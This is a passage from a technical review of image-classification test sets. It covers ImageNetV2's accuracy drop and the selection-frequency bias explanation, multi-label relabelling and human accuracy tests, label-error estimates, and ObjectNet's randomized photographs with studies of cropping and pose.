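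They then split the votes, using five per candidate to choose images and keeping the rest for checking. The replica's average selection frequency was 0.71 when measured with the five votes used to choose images, the same as ImageNet's, but 0.69 when measured with the remaining votes. The first set of votes overstated the replica's frequency by 2 to 3 points, depending on the number of votes used for the ImageNet images.

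For the last check, they kept only candidates that at least two of four held-out workers had selected, then matched from this easier pool using five other votes. If readings were exact, changing the pool would not affect accuracy, because the held-out votes would add no information about an image beyond its reading. But accuracy rose by about 3 points from 62%, while the average reading stayed within 0.2 points of the earlier replica's. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, since the two datasets have practically the same readings and differ in accuracy only because one drew its candidates from a better pool.

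### Three estimates of the remaining gap

Recht and colleagues had found that classifiers are much more accurate on images with higher selection frequencies, in both the old and the new test sets, so a lower selection frequency would reduce accuracy. To work out how much of the accuracy gap this explains, Engstrom and colleagues ask how a classifier would do on ImageNetV2 images if their true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original images.

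Suppose that 60% of the old images but only 50% of the new ones have high selection frequencies, and that a classifier gets 80% of the new images right in the high group and 50% in the low group. Its accuracy on the new set is 65%. If 60% of the new images were in the high group, its accuracy would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%, so the different mix accounts for 3 points of the accuracy gap between the two sets.

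In the notation of the earlier decomposition, S and S′ are the original and new test sets, and D′ is the distribution that S′ came from. Let D* be D′ after this reweighting. Then

acc(S) − acc(S′) = (acc(S) − acc(D*)) + (acc(D*) − acc(D′)) + (acc(D′) − acc(S′))

The first bracket is the corrected gap, which includes any adaptive overfitting and any other difference between the two sets. The middle bracket is the part due to lower selection frequencies. The last bracket is due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues treat it as negligible and give confidence intervals of at most 0.1 points, although the usual formula for 10,000 images gives nearly 1 point either way. An error of 1 point would be small compared with the whole gap but not with the corrected gap.

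The difficulty lies in estimating acc(D*), because nobody can observe a true selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues do it in three ways.

**Direct reweighting** leaves a gap of 5.7 points. It groups the new images by their number of votes out of 40, measures accuracy in each group, and weights the groups by how common each vote count is among the original images. Treating the share of 40 workers as the true frequency repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, so the estimate is probably too high. The gap rose to 7.3 points when Engstrom and colleagues used only ten of the votes, and to 8.5 when they used five.

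**The jackknife**, a standard statistical method for reducing bias, lowers the estimate by 1.1 points, to 4.6. It recalculates the estimate with one worker's votes left out and uses the change to predict the result with an unlimited number of workers. This assumes that the bias with n workers is b/n, where b is a constant. Leaving one worker out then raises the bias to b/(n − 1), and multiplying the difference by n − 1 recovers b/n. With 40 workers, leaving one out changes the estimate by only about 0.03 points, which the method multiplies by 39 to get the 1.1-point correction.

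The assumption holds only roughly. A straight line in 1/n through the results for five and ten workers predicts a final gap of 6.1 points, while a line through the results for ten and 40 workers predicts 5.2. The predicted gap keeps falling as workers are added, so 4.6 points is probably still too high.

**The parametric model** leaves an accuracy drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, the figure that later papers usually quote. It represents the true selection frequencies s in each test set as a mixture of three beta distributions, each vote as an independent draw with probability s, and accuracy as a smooth function of s. Engstrom and colleagues fit these curves to the votes and each classifier's results, then use them to calculate acc(D*). The method does not require 40 votes to reveal the true frequency, but the fitted curves must be close to the real ones. Results were similar with more than four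 times as many parameters or with fewer workers.

Selection frequency explains at least half of the gap under all three methods. The choice between 5.7 and 3.6 depends on how much one trusts an extrapolation beyond 40 workers, and the direction of the known errors favours the lower figures.

A deficit of 4.5 points in selection frequency explains 8.1 points of the drop in accuracy. This means that either accuracy climbs steeply among images that most workers select, or the two distributions differ in shape as well as in average. Engstrom and colleagues stress that the average alone does not determine the correction. If half of the workers had selected nothing, the measured difference in averages would have halved, but the effect on accuracy would have been the same. The difference of 2 to 3 points in the original votes therefore doesn't contradict the larger one in the new votes.

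Those original votes are too few for a full correction, and Engstrom and colleagues conclude only that the votes are consistent with a remaining gap of 3.6 points. A rough calculation supports this. On the original data, reweighting the raw Flickr pool with ten votes per image reduced its gap to ImageNet by 8.6 points, from 20.8 to 12.2. On the new data, ten votes per image gave a correction of 4.4 points, out of a full correction of 8.1. At the same proportion, the full correction on the original data would be about 16 points, leaving a gap of about 5.

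### The corrected slope and overfitting

Recht and colleagues had argued that overfitting was not growing, partly because the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was above 1. Engstrom and colleagues used a different collection of networks, with accuracies from 63% to 85% on the original images, and found a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it.

Each one-point gain in ImageNet accuracy still carries over to new images as a gain of about one point. Large and growing overfitting is still ruled out, because it would put the slope far below the interval, but small amounts are harder to exclude than before. At the bottom of the interval, 0.92, about 8% of each gain would fail to carry over, or 1.8 points across the whole range of networks.

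The fall in slope from 1.13 to 1.01 does not suggest overfitting either. A uniformly harder test set is enough to produce a slope above 1, and the slope moves closer to 1 as the difference in difficulty shrinks. In the skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, a test set that lowers a typical network's accuracy by 3.6 points would give a slope of about 1.07 over this range, which is inside the interval.

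The correction is more informative than the slope about overfitting that inflates all scores equally. Such overfitting would be part of the corrected gap, so it can account for at most about 3.6 points, or 5 at the upper end of the interval, unless the remaining differences between the two sets favour the new images. Before the correction, the limit was 11.7 points.

### Limits of the correction

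One of the two sources of bias that Engstrom and colleagues name but could not model is that some workers select more pictures than others, whatever the pictures show. Votes therefore vary more than the assumption of a single probability s allows. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this would explain more of the accuracy gap.

The other possible bias is that workers' standards changed. Suppose the workers who checked ImageNet around 2010 wanted the object to be prominent, while those in 2018 accepted an image if the object was visible at all. The original images would then have passed both tests and the new ones only the second, so the original images would be easier. Correcting for this would require knowing more about how both groups made their decisions. This bias, too, would leave less of the gap to be explained by overfitting or other kinds of distribution shift.

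Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for a classifier. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that ResNet-50 generally does better on classes with high selection frequencies, but with clear exceptions. For example, nearly every annotator may accept the label of an image that contains several objects, but the network may predict one of the other objects. Matching selection frequencies perfectly would not remove such differences in difficulty. Where the correction does explain part of the gap, it does not identify what makes images with lower selection frequencies hard.

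The four researchers who made ImageNetV2 have continued to treat the drop as a weakness of classifiers. They all co-wrote *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, which appeared at the same 2020 conference as the paper by Engstrom and colleagues and reports that trained people score about equally on both sets. Taori and colleagues, three of whom worked on ImageNetV2, reason that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap because people have thoroughly reviewed the test sets' labels, and they cite the similar human scores as support. Neither paper cites the work on matching bias.

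The human result is compatible with the bias. The trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds per image and could consult a guide and example pictures, so they may well have recognised objects that a paid worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures would miss. If so, the new images are harder to recognise at a glance but still recognisable, and a better classifier could close the gap.

### Harder images and a real drop

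Classifiers really are about 12 points less accurate on ImageNetV2, as anyone who runs them on the published files will see, but Engstrom and colleagues changed the explanation for the drop. About 8 of the points come from images that people also select less often, which entered the dataset because the matching relied on noisy votes. If the new images had been as easy for people to recognise as the old ones, the drop would have been about 4 points.

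Later papers often fail to separate the whole accuracy drop from the part left unexplained. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) gives "less than 3.6%" as the size of the whole drop, but that figure is the estimate of the unexplained part. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) states that the discrepancy "is explained by a statistical bias", which overlooks the remainder. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) states that only 3.6% of the gap remained unexplained, but the remainder is 3.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the gap. It also presents the bias as an alternative to Recht and colleagues' view that the new images are slightly harder. The two explanations are largely the same, because the bias caused harder images to be selected.

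ImageNetV2 therefore remains useful for comparing classifiers, because all of them are tested on the same 10,000 images. But its 12-point drop overstates how much accuracy they would lose on new photographs that were as difficult as the original ones. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* argues that images with several valid labels also cause part of the drop.

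## Relabelling the images and testing people on them

Recht et al. and Engstrom et al. measured the drop on ImageNetV2 mainly by top-1 accuracy, which accepts only one label per image, although many images have several correct labels. If ImageNetV2 contains more such images than the original validation set, classifiers will score lower on it even if they recognise its objects equally well. To check whether it does, researchers have relabelled both sets, and one team also tested trained people on them.

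### Multi-label accuracy

One validation photograph shows a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground, with a picket fence behind them. All five are ImageNet classes, but the label is "picket fence", so top-1 accuracy counts a prediction of "groom" as an error. Overlapping classes cause the same problem even when there is only one object. The class "tusker" covers any animal with visible tusks, so "tusker" and "African elephant" can both be right for the same animal. Other pictures are ambiguous, such as a shore that could belong to a lake or the sea.

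Top-5 accuracy makes up for this, but it is too lenient when classes are similar. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier that cannot tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct. Multi-label accuracy instead counts the model's top prediction as correct if it is in the image's set of valid labels.

Suppose a classifier always predicts a valid label, and its prediction matches the assigned label half the time when an image has several valid labels. If 20% of the old images and 40% of the new ones have several valid labels, its top-1 accuracy is 90% on the old set and 80% on the new one. Its multi-label accuracy is 100% on both, so the whole 10-point gap comes from counting other valid labels as errors.

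### Five people take the test

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 original validation images and 20,683 images from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They collected the top predictions of 72 models published between 2012 and 2018, and three of them spent three months marking the 182,597 distinct predictions as correct or incorrect. They found more than one valid label for 18.2% of the original images. Models scored a median of 8.9 points higher in multi-label accuracy than in top-1 accuracy, but their ranking changed little.

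Five members of the team then took the test. They practised on other validation images, but not on any from ImageNetV2. Their training included exercises with immediate feedback on groups of similar animals, such as terriers and monkeys. The test mixed 1,000 original images with 1,000 from ImageNetV2 and took a median of 36 hours to complete. Labellers A, B and C had seen the images during the relabelling, so they did not look at them for six months before training. D and E had never seen them. Because people can name objects that no model had predicted, the team reviewed the human answers afterwards, mixing them with model predictions to reduce bias.

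| | Original images (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

All figures are multi-label accuracies, and because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the scores shown. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best networks of the time, and FixRes was also trained on a billion Instagram images. With 1,000 images per set, chance could move one person's gap by about 2 points either way, so human accuracy could still have dropped slightly. A human drop as large as the models' is unlikely because all five people had gaps below 1 point, although their results are not fully independent, since they all labelled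 the same images.

People and models also made different mistakes. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27, of which 19 showed objects. On the 590 object classes, the people scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on both sets, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

### Why people lose so little on harder images

Crowd workers had selected the ImageNetV2 images less often than the original ones, probably because the new images are harder to recognise at a glance. The trained labellers' times fit this explanation, since the median labeller needed at most a minute for 756 of the original images and 714 of the new ones, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. On these quickly labelled images alone, the accuracy gap between the two sets shrinks to 3.9 points for FixRes and 3.6 for AdvProp, as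 one would expect if part of the models' drop comes from images that people also find harder but can still recognise with some effort.

Scores near 100% don't fully explain the small human gaps. In the skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, an increase in difficulty that lowers FixRes's score from 95.5% to 89.6% would lower Human E's from 97.3% to about 93.2%, but Human E scored 96.5%. Whatever makes the new images harder for networks therefore has much less effect on a trained person with time to look.

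*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* points out that it is unclear which version of ImageNetV2 the 1,000 test images came from. Shankar and colleagues had relabelled all three versions, and models do better on the easiest one than on the original validation set. If the sample included images from the easier versions, it would understate the gaps for both people and models on MatchedFrequency, the version most papers use.

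### Does single-label scoring cause the drop?

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Esla Timothy Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 classifiers on both sets. The gaps in top-1 accuracy ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With multi-label accuracy, the gaps ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models had gaps below 1 point. The team concluded that the drop is largely due to single-label scoring, but the other 237 models still lost a point or more with multi-label accuracy.

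The larger problem is that the labels for the two sets came from different procedures. For the original images, the team used ReaL ("reassessed labels"), which *Are we done with ImageNet?* introduced in 2020. Its researchers chose six models whose predictions together covered nearly all the valid labels in a small expert-labelled sample. If all six predicted an image's original label, they kept it without further checks, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Crowd workers judged up to eight candidate labels for each remaining image. This left 3,163 images without any label.

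The ImageNetV2 labels come from Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. They had two people label each image and showed them 20 candidate labels from one strong model. For 6,425 of the 10,000 images, the two disagreed or left out the original label, so a more experienced annotator corrected the list and added missing labels. ImageNetV2 images had more candidate labels than the original images and often a further round of review, while many original images had no human review.

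By these labels, about 16% of the original images and 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, a difference of 32 points. Anzaku and colleagues report that when Shankar and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each set, using the same procedure for both, they found 30.0% and 34.4%, a difference of about 4 points.

Other relabellings also show how much the estimates depend on the procedure. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports several valid labels for 33.3% of the original validation images and lists earlier estimates from 11.0% to 21.6%. The estimate by Shankar and colleagues rose from 18.2% in their large relabelling to 30.0% in their 1,000-image test, probably because reviewers also considered the human answers in the test.

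A more generous set of labels raises accuracy by itself. Suppose a classifier names a real object other than the assigned one in 10% of the images in each set. If annotators have listed all of these objects for the new images but only half of them for the old ones, multi-label scoring adds 10 points on the new set and 5 on the old. The gap shrinks by 5 points although the two sets are equally difficult. ReaL scoring also leaves out the 3,163 original images without a label. These are probably harder than average, so leaving them out raises accuracy on the old set and widens the gap. Without a single procedure for both sets, nobody can tell how much of the narrowing is real.

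*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* also compares images with the same number of labels and finds broadly similar multi-label accuracy on the two sets. This comparison has the same weakness, because an image with one label in ReaL might have had three under the ImageNetV2 procedure, so the groups may not contain the same kinds of images.

A rough calculation suggests that extra labels explain little of the drop. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that top-1 accuracy is about 10 points lower on images with several valid labels than on images with one, while multi-label accuracy is the same on both. If the share of images with several labels is 4.4 percentage points higher in the new test set, top-1 accuracy should fall by about 0.4 points. Even if the share were 32 percentage points higher, accuracy would fall by only about 3 points.

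The gaps in multi-label accuracy that Shankar and colleagues measured are smaller than the 11 to 12 points typical for top-1 accuracy. Models' higher starting scores are enough to explain most of this difference, because a given increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points when it is near 100%. In the skill-and-difficulty model, the increase in difficulty that took ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy from 78.3% to 67.0% would lower multi-label accuracy by about 9.6 points for ResNet-50, 5.5 for AdvProp and 4.3 for FixRes. The observed losses were 8.4, 5.3 and 5.9 points.

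### What experts found in the remaining errors

Multi-label accuracy can count a new model's correct answer as wrong if the reviewers never considered that label. In 2022, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, checked all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network, ViT-3B, made on the original images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. A panel of five reviewers examined each one. In one case, they confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and searching for pictures of that city's taxis.

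The panel decided that about 44% of the apparent mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases or images with faulty labels. ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining errors were "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes.

Vasudevan and colleagues also reviewed 100 of the network's more than 900 apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were not clear mistakes. The share was similar on the original ImageNet set, which suggests that missing and faulty labels affect the two sets about equally, relative to the number of errors. If review removes nearly half the errors from both sets, the percentage-point gap between their error rates also shrinks by nearly half, but the ratio between the rates stays about the same.

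By 2022, the best models had overtaken Human E, the best of the five people, on the 1,000 original images of the human test. With the labels updated in the review, Human E scored 97.4%, compared with 97.8% for ViT-3B and 98.6% for another model, Greedy Soups. Human E remained slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0% against 98.1% and 98.8%. The panel did not repeat the human comparison on ImageNetV2.

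Expert review is too slow for hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues automated it in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023). Their program first removes errors that come from overlapping classes or missing labels. It then looks for explanations that would make the remaining errors less serious, such as confusion between similar classes or an object that has no ImageNet class. When the program found an explanation for a ViT-3B error, it agreed with the expert panel 73% of the time.

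Across 962 models, missing labels accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors in some groups of classes, and unexplained errors fell faster than total errors as models improved. On ImageNet-A, Peychev and colleagues could explain at most about half of the errors for the best models, compared with up to 85% of multi-label errors on ImageNet. Overlapping classes caused less than 1% of the ImageNet-A errors. Ambiguity between classes is therefore unlikely to explain most of the low accuracy on ImageNet-A.

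### Wrong labels in the original set

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel the whole original ImageNet validation set and draw a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately. The annotators saw suggestions from models and could consult wildlife databases. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no ImageNet object.

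This is far more than the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues found in 1,500 of the competition's test images. Some of the errors, such as a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, are easy to miss without expert knowledge. The new rule is also stricter, since a label can count as wrong if it names something too small or inconspicuous for the annotators to draw a box around.

The two full relabellings often disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReaL with the labels by Volkov and colleagues on 48,912 images. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. About 6% of the original labels are wrong by both standards, and about 20% are wrong by at least one. This range matters when interpreting estimates of label errors in the later test sets.

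### Wrong labels in the later test sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated these errors without relabelling every set by using two models that tend to make different mistakes. When both models gave the same answer for an image, they counted how often that answer differed from the label. They measured how often the shared answer was wrong on the original validation set by comparing it with their new labels. If the shared answer differed from the label more often than this in another test set, they attributed the excess to wrong labels. The last column below gives their estimates as a share of the whole set.

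| Test set | Images on which both models agree | Shared answer differs from label | Rate expected from ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet, classes shared with ImageNet | 11,916 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

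Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they ignore wrong labels on images where the models disagree. But the method assumes the models are wrong together equally often on every set. This is doubtful for unusual pictures, and especially for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose images that fool classifiers. Also, the expected rate comes from labels that allow several answers, while the later sets have one label per image. If both models correctly name a second object in an ImageNetV2 picture, the method counts the label as wrong. The estimates could therefore be too high.

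Guo studied sets made up only of images that classifiers get wrong. Such sets should contain many label errors, because a correct prediction is counted as wrong when the label is wrong. Of the original validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group missed, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11% of the whole set. All 66 also missed 726 images in ImageNetV2, and 67% of those had wrong labels according to the annotations by Anzaku and colleagues.

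Mislabelled images that every classifier gets wrong thus make up about 4.8% of ImageNetV2 and 2.3% of the original set. Taken at face value, the difference explains about 2.5 points of every classifier's top-1 drop. This is uncertain because the two sets were again labelled by different procedures, and the ImageNetV2 annotators chose from one model's suggestions, which may have left out a correct but unusual label. Crowd workers would probably select mislabelled images less often, so these points are likely to overlap with those that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency.

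For ImageNet-A, Guo had one person check the labels of 200 randomly chosen images without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could decide on 140 of them and found that 10% were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 16%. On the original validation images of the same 200 classes, 6.5% of labels are wrong, so there is no clear sign that ImageNet-A has more errors. But the error rate across all 200 checked images could be anywhere from 7%, if the labels of the 60 undecided images are all right, to 37%, if they are all wrong.

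Applying a simplified version of ImageNet-A's filter to the original validation images of these classes left a set in which 24% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet-A, people also picked out clear images after filtering, which may be why the published set has fewer errors. Label errors of around 10% are too few to explain the very low scores of the older classifiers on ImageNet-A.

The same annotator rejected 34% of 96 labels on drawings from ImageNet-Sketch and 66% of 32 labels on photographs from ObjectNet. These rates do not apply to the full sets, because the pictures came from ImageNet-Hard, which keeps only images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. The people who took the ObjectNet photographs knew what they were photographing, so a rejected label there may mean only that the annotator could not recognise the object.

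## ObjectNet: photographs taken to order with random backgrounds, poses and viewpoints

The pictures in ImageNet and ImageNetV2 come mostly from Flickr, where people post photographs they want others to see. A chair on Flickr usually stands upright in a dining room and faces the camera. A classifier can learn to rely on such patterns, for example by treating a kitchen as a sign that the object is a kettle. This doesn't lower its test accuracy if the test pictures share the same patterns. Barbu and colleagues wanted a test set in which the room, pose and viewpoint give no clue to the object, so they paid people to take the photographs.

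### How workers took the photographs

Workers on Mechanical Turk opened the task on their phones and chose one object they had at home from a list of ten. The lists favoured objects with few photographs so far, which kept the classes similar in size. Workers saw a description of each object in one to four words. Barbu and colleagues showed no example pictures, except rough sketches of forks and spoons, because workers might have looked for objects that resembled the examples.

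The phone then gave three randomly drawn instructions. The worker had to take the object to the kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom, put it in one of 50 poses, and photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. To explain the pose, the app showed a rectangular prism with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the prism from the object's usual position to the required one, and the prism then stayed on the camera screen so the worker could line up the object with it. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the requested pose. They received no advice on how to keep an object in place, so some propped it up and others held it.

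Workers, 5,982 of them, took 95,824 photographs. Barbu and colleagues had every photograph checked by hand and removed about 48%. In 23% of all the photographs, workers who did not own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. 20% came from places where many workers shared the same rooms, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. Some photographs had more than one of these faults. Classifiers easily recognise objects in pictures of screens, so keeping these photographs would have raised accuracy without testing how well classifiers recognise real objects in real rooms.

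The classes came from a list of 420 common household objects. The team dropped 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, private or confusing, such as beds and fire alarms, and 52 that too few workers owned. The remaining 313 are all indoor objects that a person can pick up or turn, and 113 of them match an ImageNet class.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its makers forbid training on the test set. The copy of the licence on Hugging Face adds two conditions to a standard Creative Commons licence. Nobody may ever use ObjectNet to tune a model's parameters, and anyone who posts single images must keep the one-pixel red border that makes copies easy to find. The makers ban training because a network can often adapt to a new dataset from a few images per class, so a high score after such training would be weak evidence that it copes with unfamiliar pictures.

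### The drop and its breakdown

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). Each network's top-1 and top-5 accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes. PNASNet lost only about 11 points of top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of narrowing. Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. These differences may partly reflect how the team matched ObjectNet's class names to ImageNet's.

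Each ObjectNet photograph comes with its instructions, so researchers can compare accuracy across rooms, poses and viewpoints. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. The best rooms were 15 points ahead of the worst. The difference was 20 points for poses and 15 for viewpoints. The team concluded that these three properties explain much of the drop, and that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels under the better conditions alone.

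The ranking exaggerates these differences. Barbu and colleagues expected roughly equal results if the room did not matter, but chance alone would produce a gap between the best and worst rooms. ResNet-152 got 29% of the photographs right, and an average class has about 41 photographs per room. If the room made no difference, the accuracy measured for such a class in one room would have a standard error of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or 7.1 points. The best and worst of four such measurements differ by 2.06 standard errors on average, or 14.6 points, which is almost the whole reported difference. The same calculation for three viewpoints gives about 10 points.

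Chance has less effect in classes that the network nearly always gets wrong, so these two figures are somewhat too high for a real mix of classes. Even so, the true effect of the room could be far smaller than 15 points. With 50 poses, there are only about three photographs per pose in each class, and Barbu and colleagues warn that some of their pose groups contain few images. ImageNetV2's matching had a similar flaw, because it used the same noisy results both to choose and to judge. A fairer estimate would use half of the photographs to find each class's best room and the other half to measure that room's lead.

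Even at face value, the three differences are too small to explain the whole drop. They compare the worst condition with the best, while ObjectNet accuracy is an average over all conditions. If the conditions are evenly spaced, the best room is 7.5 points above average, the best pose 10 points and the best viewpoint 7.5 points. Choosing the best of each would recover 25 of the 40 to 45 points, if the gains are additive. Barbu and colleagues do not report how much accuracy they recovered in their own calculation. Each class has only about 160 photographs for 600 combinations of room, pose and viewpoint, so looking for the best combination would come close to selecting the photographs that the network classified correctly.

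### The fine-tuning test

Barbu and colleagues also tested whether ObjectNet is hard only because its pictures look unfamiliar in some simple way, such as the quality of phone cameras. If so, a network should adapt after training on a few examples. They made a one-time exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of it. On the 113 shared classes, top-1 accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On all 313 classes, it reached only 31% with 64 images per class.

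In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, training on 8 images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues took the smaller gain of 10 points on ObjectNet as evidence that the dataset is hard because of its random rooms, poses and viewpoints, rather than any particular look of its pictures. But the networks in the survey started from a single image of each class, while ResNet-152 had already learned the shared classes from about 1,300 ImageNet photographs each, so it had less to gain from eight more images.

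The test makes it unlikely that the whole drop came from a simple, constant difference in appearance, because 64 examples per class should then have removed more than about half of it. However, retraining the last layer only changes how the network weighs the visual features it already computes. If those features describe a small mug on a crowded shelf poorly, new weights will not help much. The slow improvement is therefore consistent with clutter as well as poses as the explanation.

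### What the random instructions control

ObjectNet controls for background by randomizing the room in which each object is photographed, so a kettle is as likely to appear in a bathroom as in a kitchen. A classifier therefore gains nothing on average by guessing "kettle" when it detects a kitchen. Giving photographers random instructions also makes comparisons within the dataset fair. Bedroom and kitchen photographs should on average cover the same mix of objects, camera phones and homes, so a reliable difference in accuracy between them would have to come from the room.

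The controls are imperfect even within ObjectNet. The team removed almost half of the photographs, and the proportion removed varied between conditions. The recorded pose is the one requested, and Barbu and colleagues expect the actual poses to be less evenly spread because some objects are hard to turn. An upside-down teapot has to be held, and the hand may cover part of it, so an apparent effect of pose can include an effect of the hand.

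The comparison with ImageNet is not randomized, because nobody assigned photographs at random to the two datasets. ObjectNet's photographs come from phones, often in poor indoor light, while ImageNet's come from whatever cameras Flickr users owned. The homes, individual objects, clutter and framing also differ. ObjectNet is easier in some of these respects, since Barbu and colleagues describe its objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden behind others. The drop of 40 to 45 points is the net result of all these differences, and we cannot use the random instructions to work out how much of it comes from the room, pose and viewpoint.

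As a comparison group, the same workers could also have photographed the same objects upright, in their usual room and from an ordinary angle. Any drop in accuracy between ImageNet and these ordinary photographs would come from the phones, homes and objects, and any further drop from the unusual conditions. Some of ObjectNet's photographs fit this description by chance, but not many, because the 18,574 photographs in the classes shared with ImageNet average only about 31 for each of the 600 combinations of background, pose and viewpoint.

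### Cropping the photographs to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the drop in accuracy might come from clutter. ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, while ObjectNet pictures tend to show several, so a network trained on ImageNet may classify an object other than the labelled one. Top-5 accuracy only partly corrects for this, because all five predictions may be other objects in the picture.

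To test this, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network with or without boxes, probably because most of those photographs show a single pin held at about the same distance from the camera.

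These gains are relative to Borji's own results on the full photographs, which were lower than the results Barbu and colleagues published. Compared with the published results, the boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points. Barbu's team had not yet released its code, and Borji suggests that the team may have averaged predictions over several altered copies of each picture, which raises accuracy. Even if the boxes added 30 points to the published results, at least 15 points of the gap would remain.

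The same boxes helped much less in a later test of 15 ResNets, most of them larger than those in the earlier studies. Nearly all gained 4 to 7 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 41.6% for the best network trained only on ImageNet, and from 58.7% to 63.8% for the best one trained on about 300 million images. On these figures, clutter explains only a small part of the drop.

Image resolution may account for some of the difference between the two results. A crop removes other objects, but it also enlarges the object in the network's input. This matters most for a network that shrinks every picture to about 224 pixels across, a common size for the networks Borji used. The later test used 480-pixel crops, in which a small object already had more detail. Part of the 20 to 30 points may therefore come from the object's larger size rather than the absence of clutter. A crop also removes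 most of the room, so it cannot separate the effect of clutter from that of an unusual background.

While drawing the boxes, Borji found other sources of difficulty that the instructions did not control. Hands covered parts of socks and shovels, a printer stood in dim light, and one container was recognisable as pet food only from its text. Some pictures were mislabelled, including ones labelled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray. An earlier version of the study, *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), reproduces dozens of photographs that people are likely to find hard, including many of printers and remote controls. It also lists easily confused classes, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths.

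### Changing only the pose

Computer graphics make it possible to rotate an object without changing anything else in the picture. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rendered detailed 3D models of 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a table lamp. They rotated each object around one of three axes in front of two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the pictures was not itself a serious obstacle.

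All 38 networks tested were less accurate on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and by 29.5 on average. Accuracy was lowest when objects were turned 90 degrees. Networks trained on very large datasets generally lost less, and the best of them was trained on 300 million images.

This is good evidence that pose alone can cause a large drop, but the size of its effect in ObjectNet is unknown. The rendered set covers only 17 objects, most of them too large for a kitchen, and it deliberately includes extreme poses. Abbas and Deny also tested classifiers on videos of real objects, which workers had filmed while walking around them. Across ten classes, accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, where it was 10.4 points lower than on ImageNet. The drop may be smaller because someone walking around an upright chair never films it from below.

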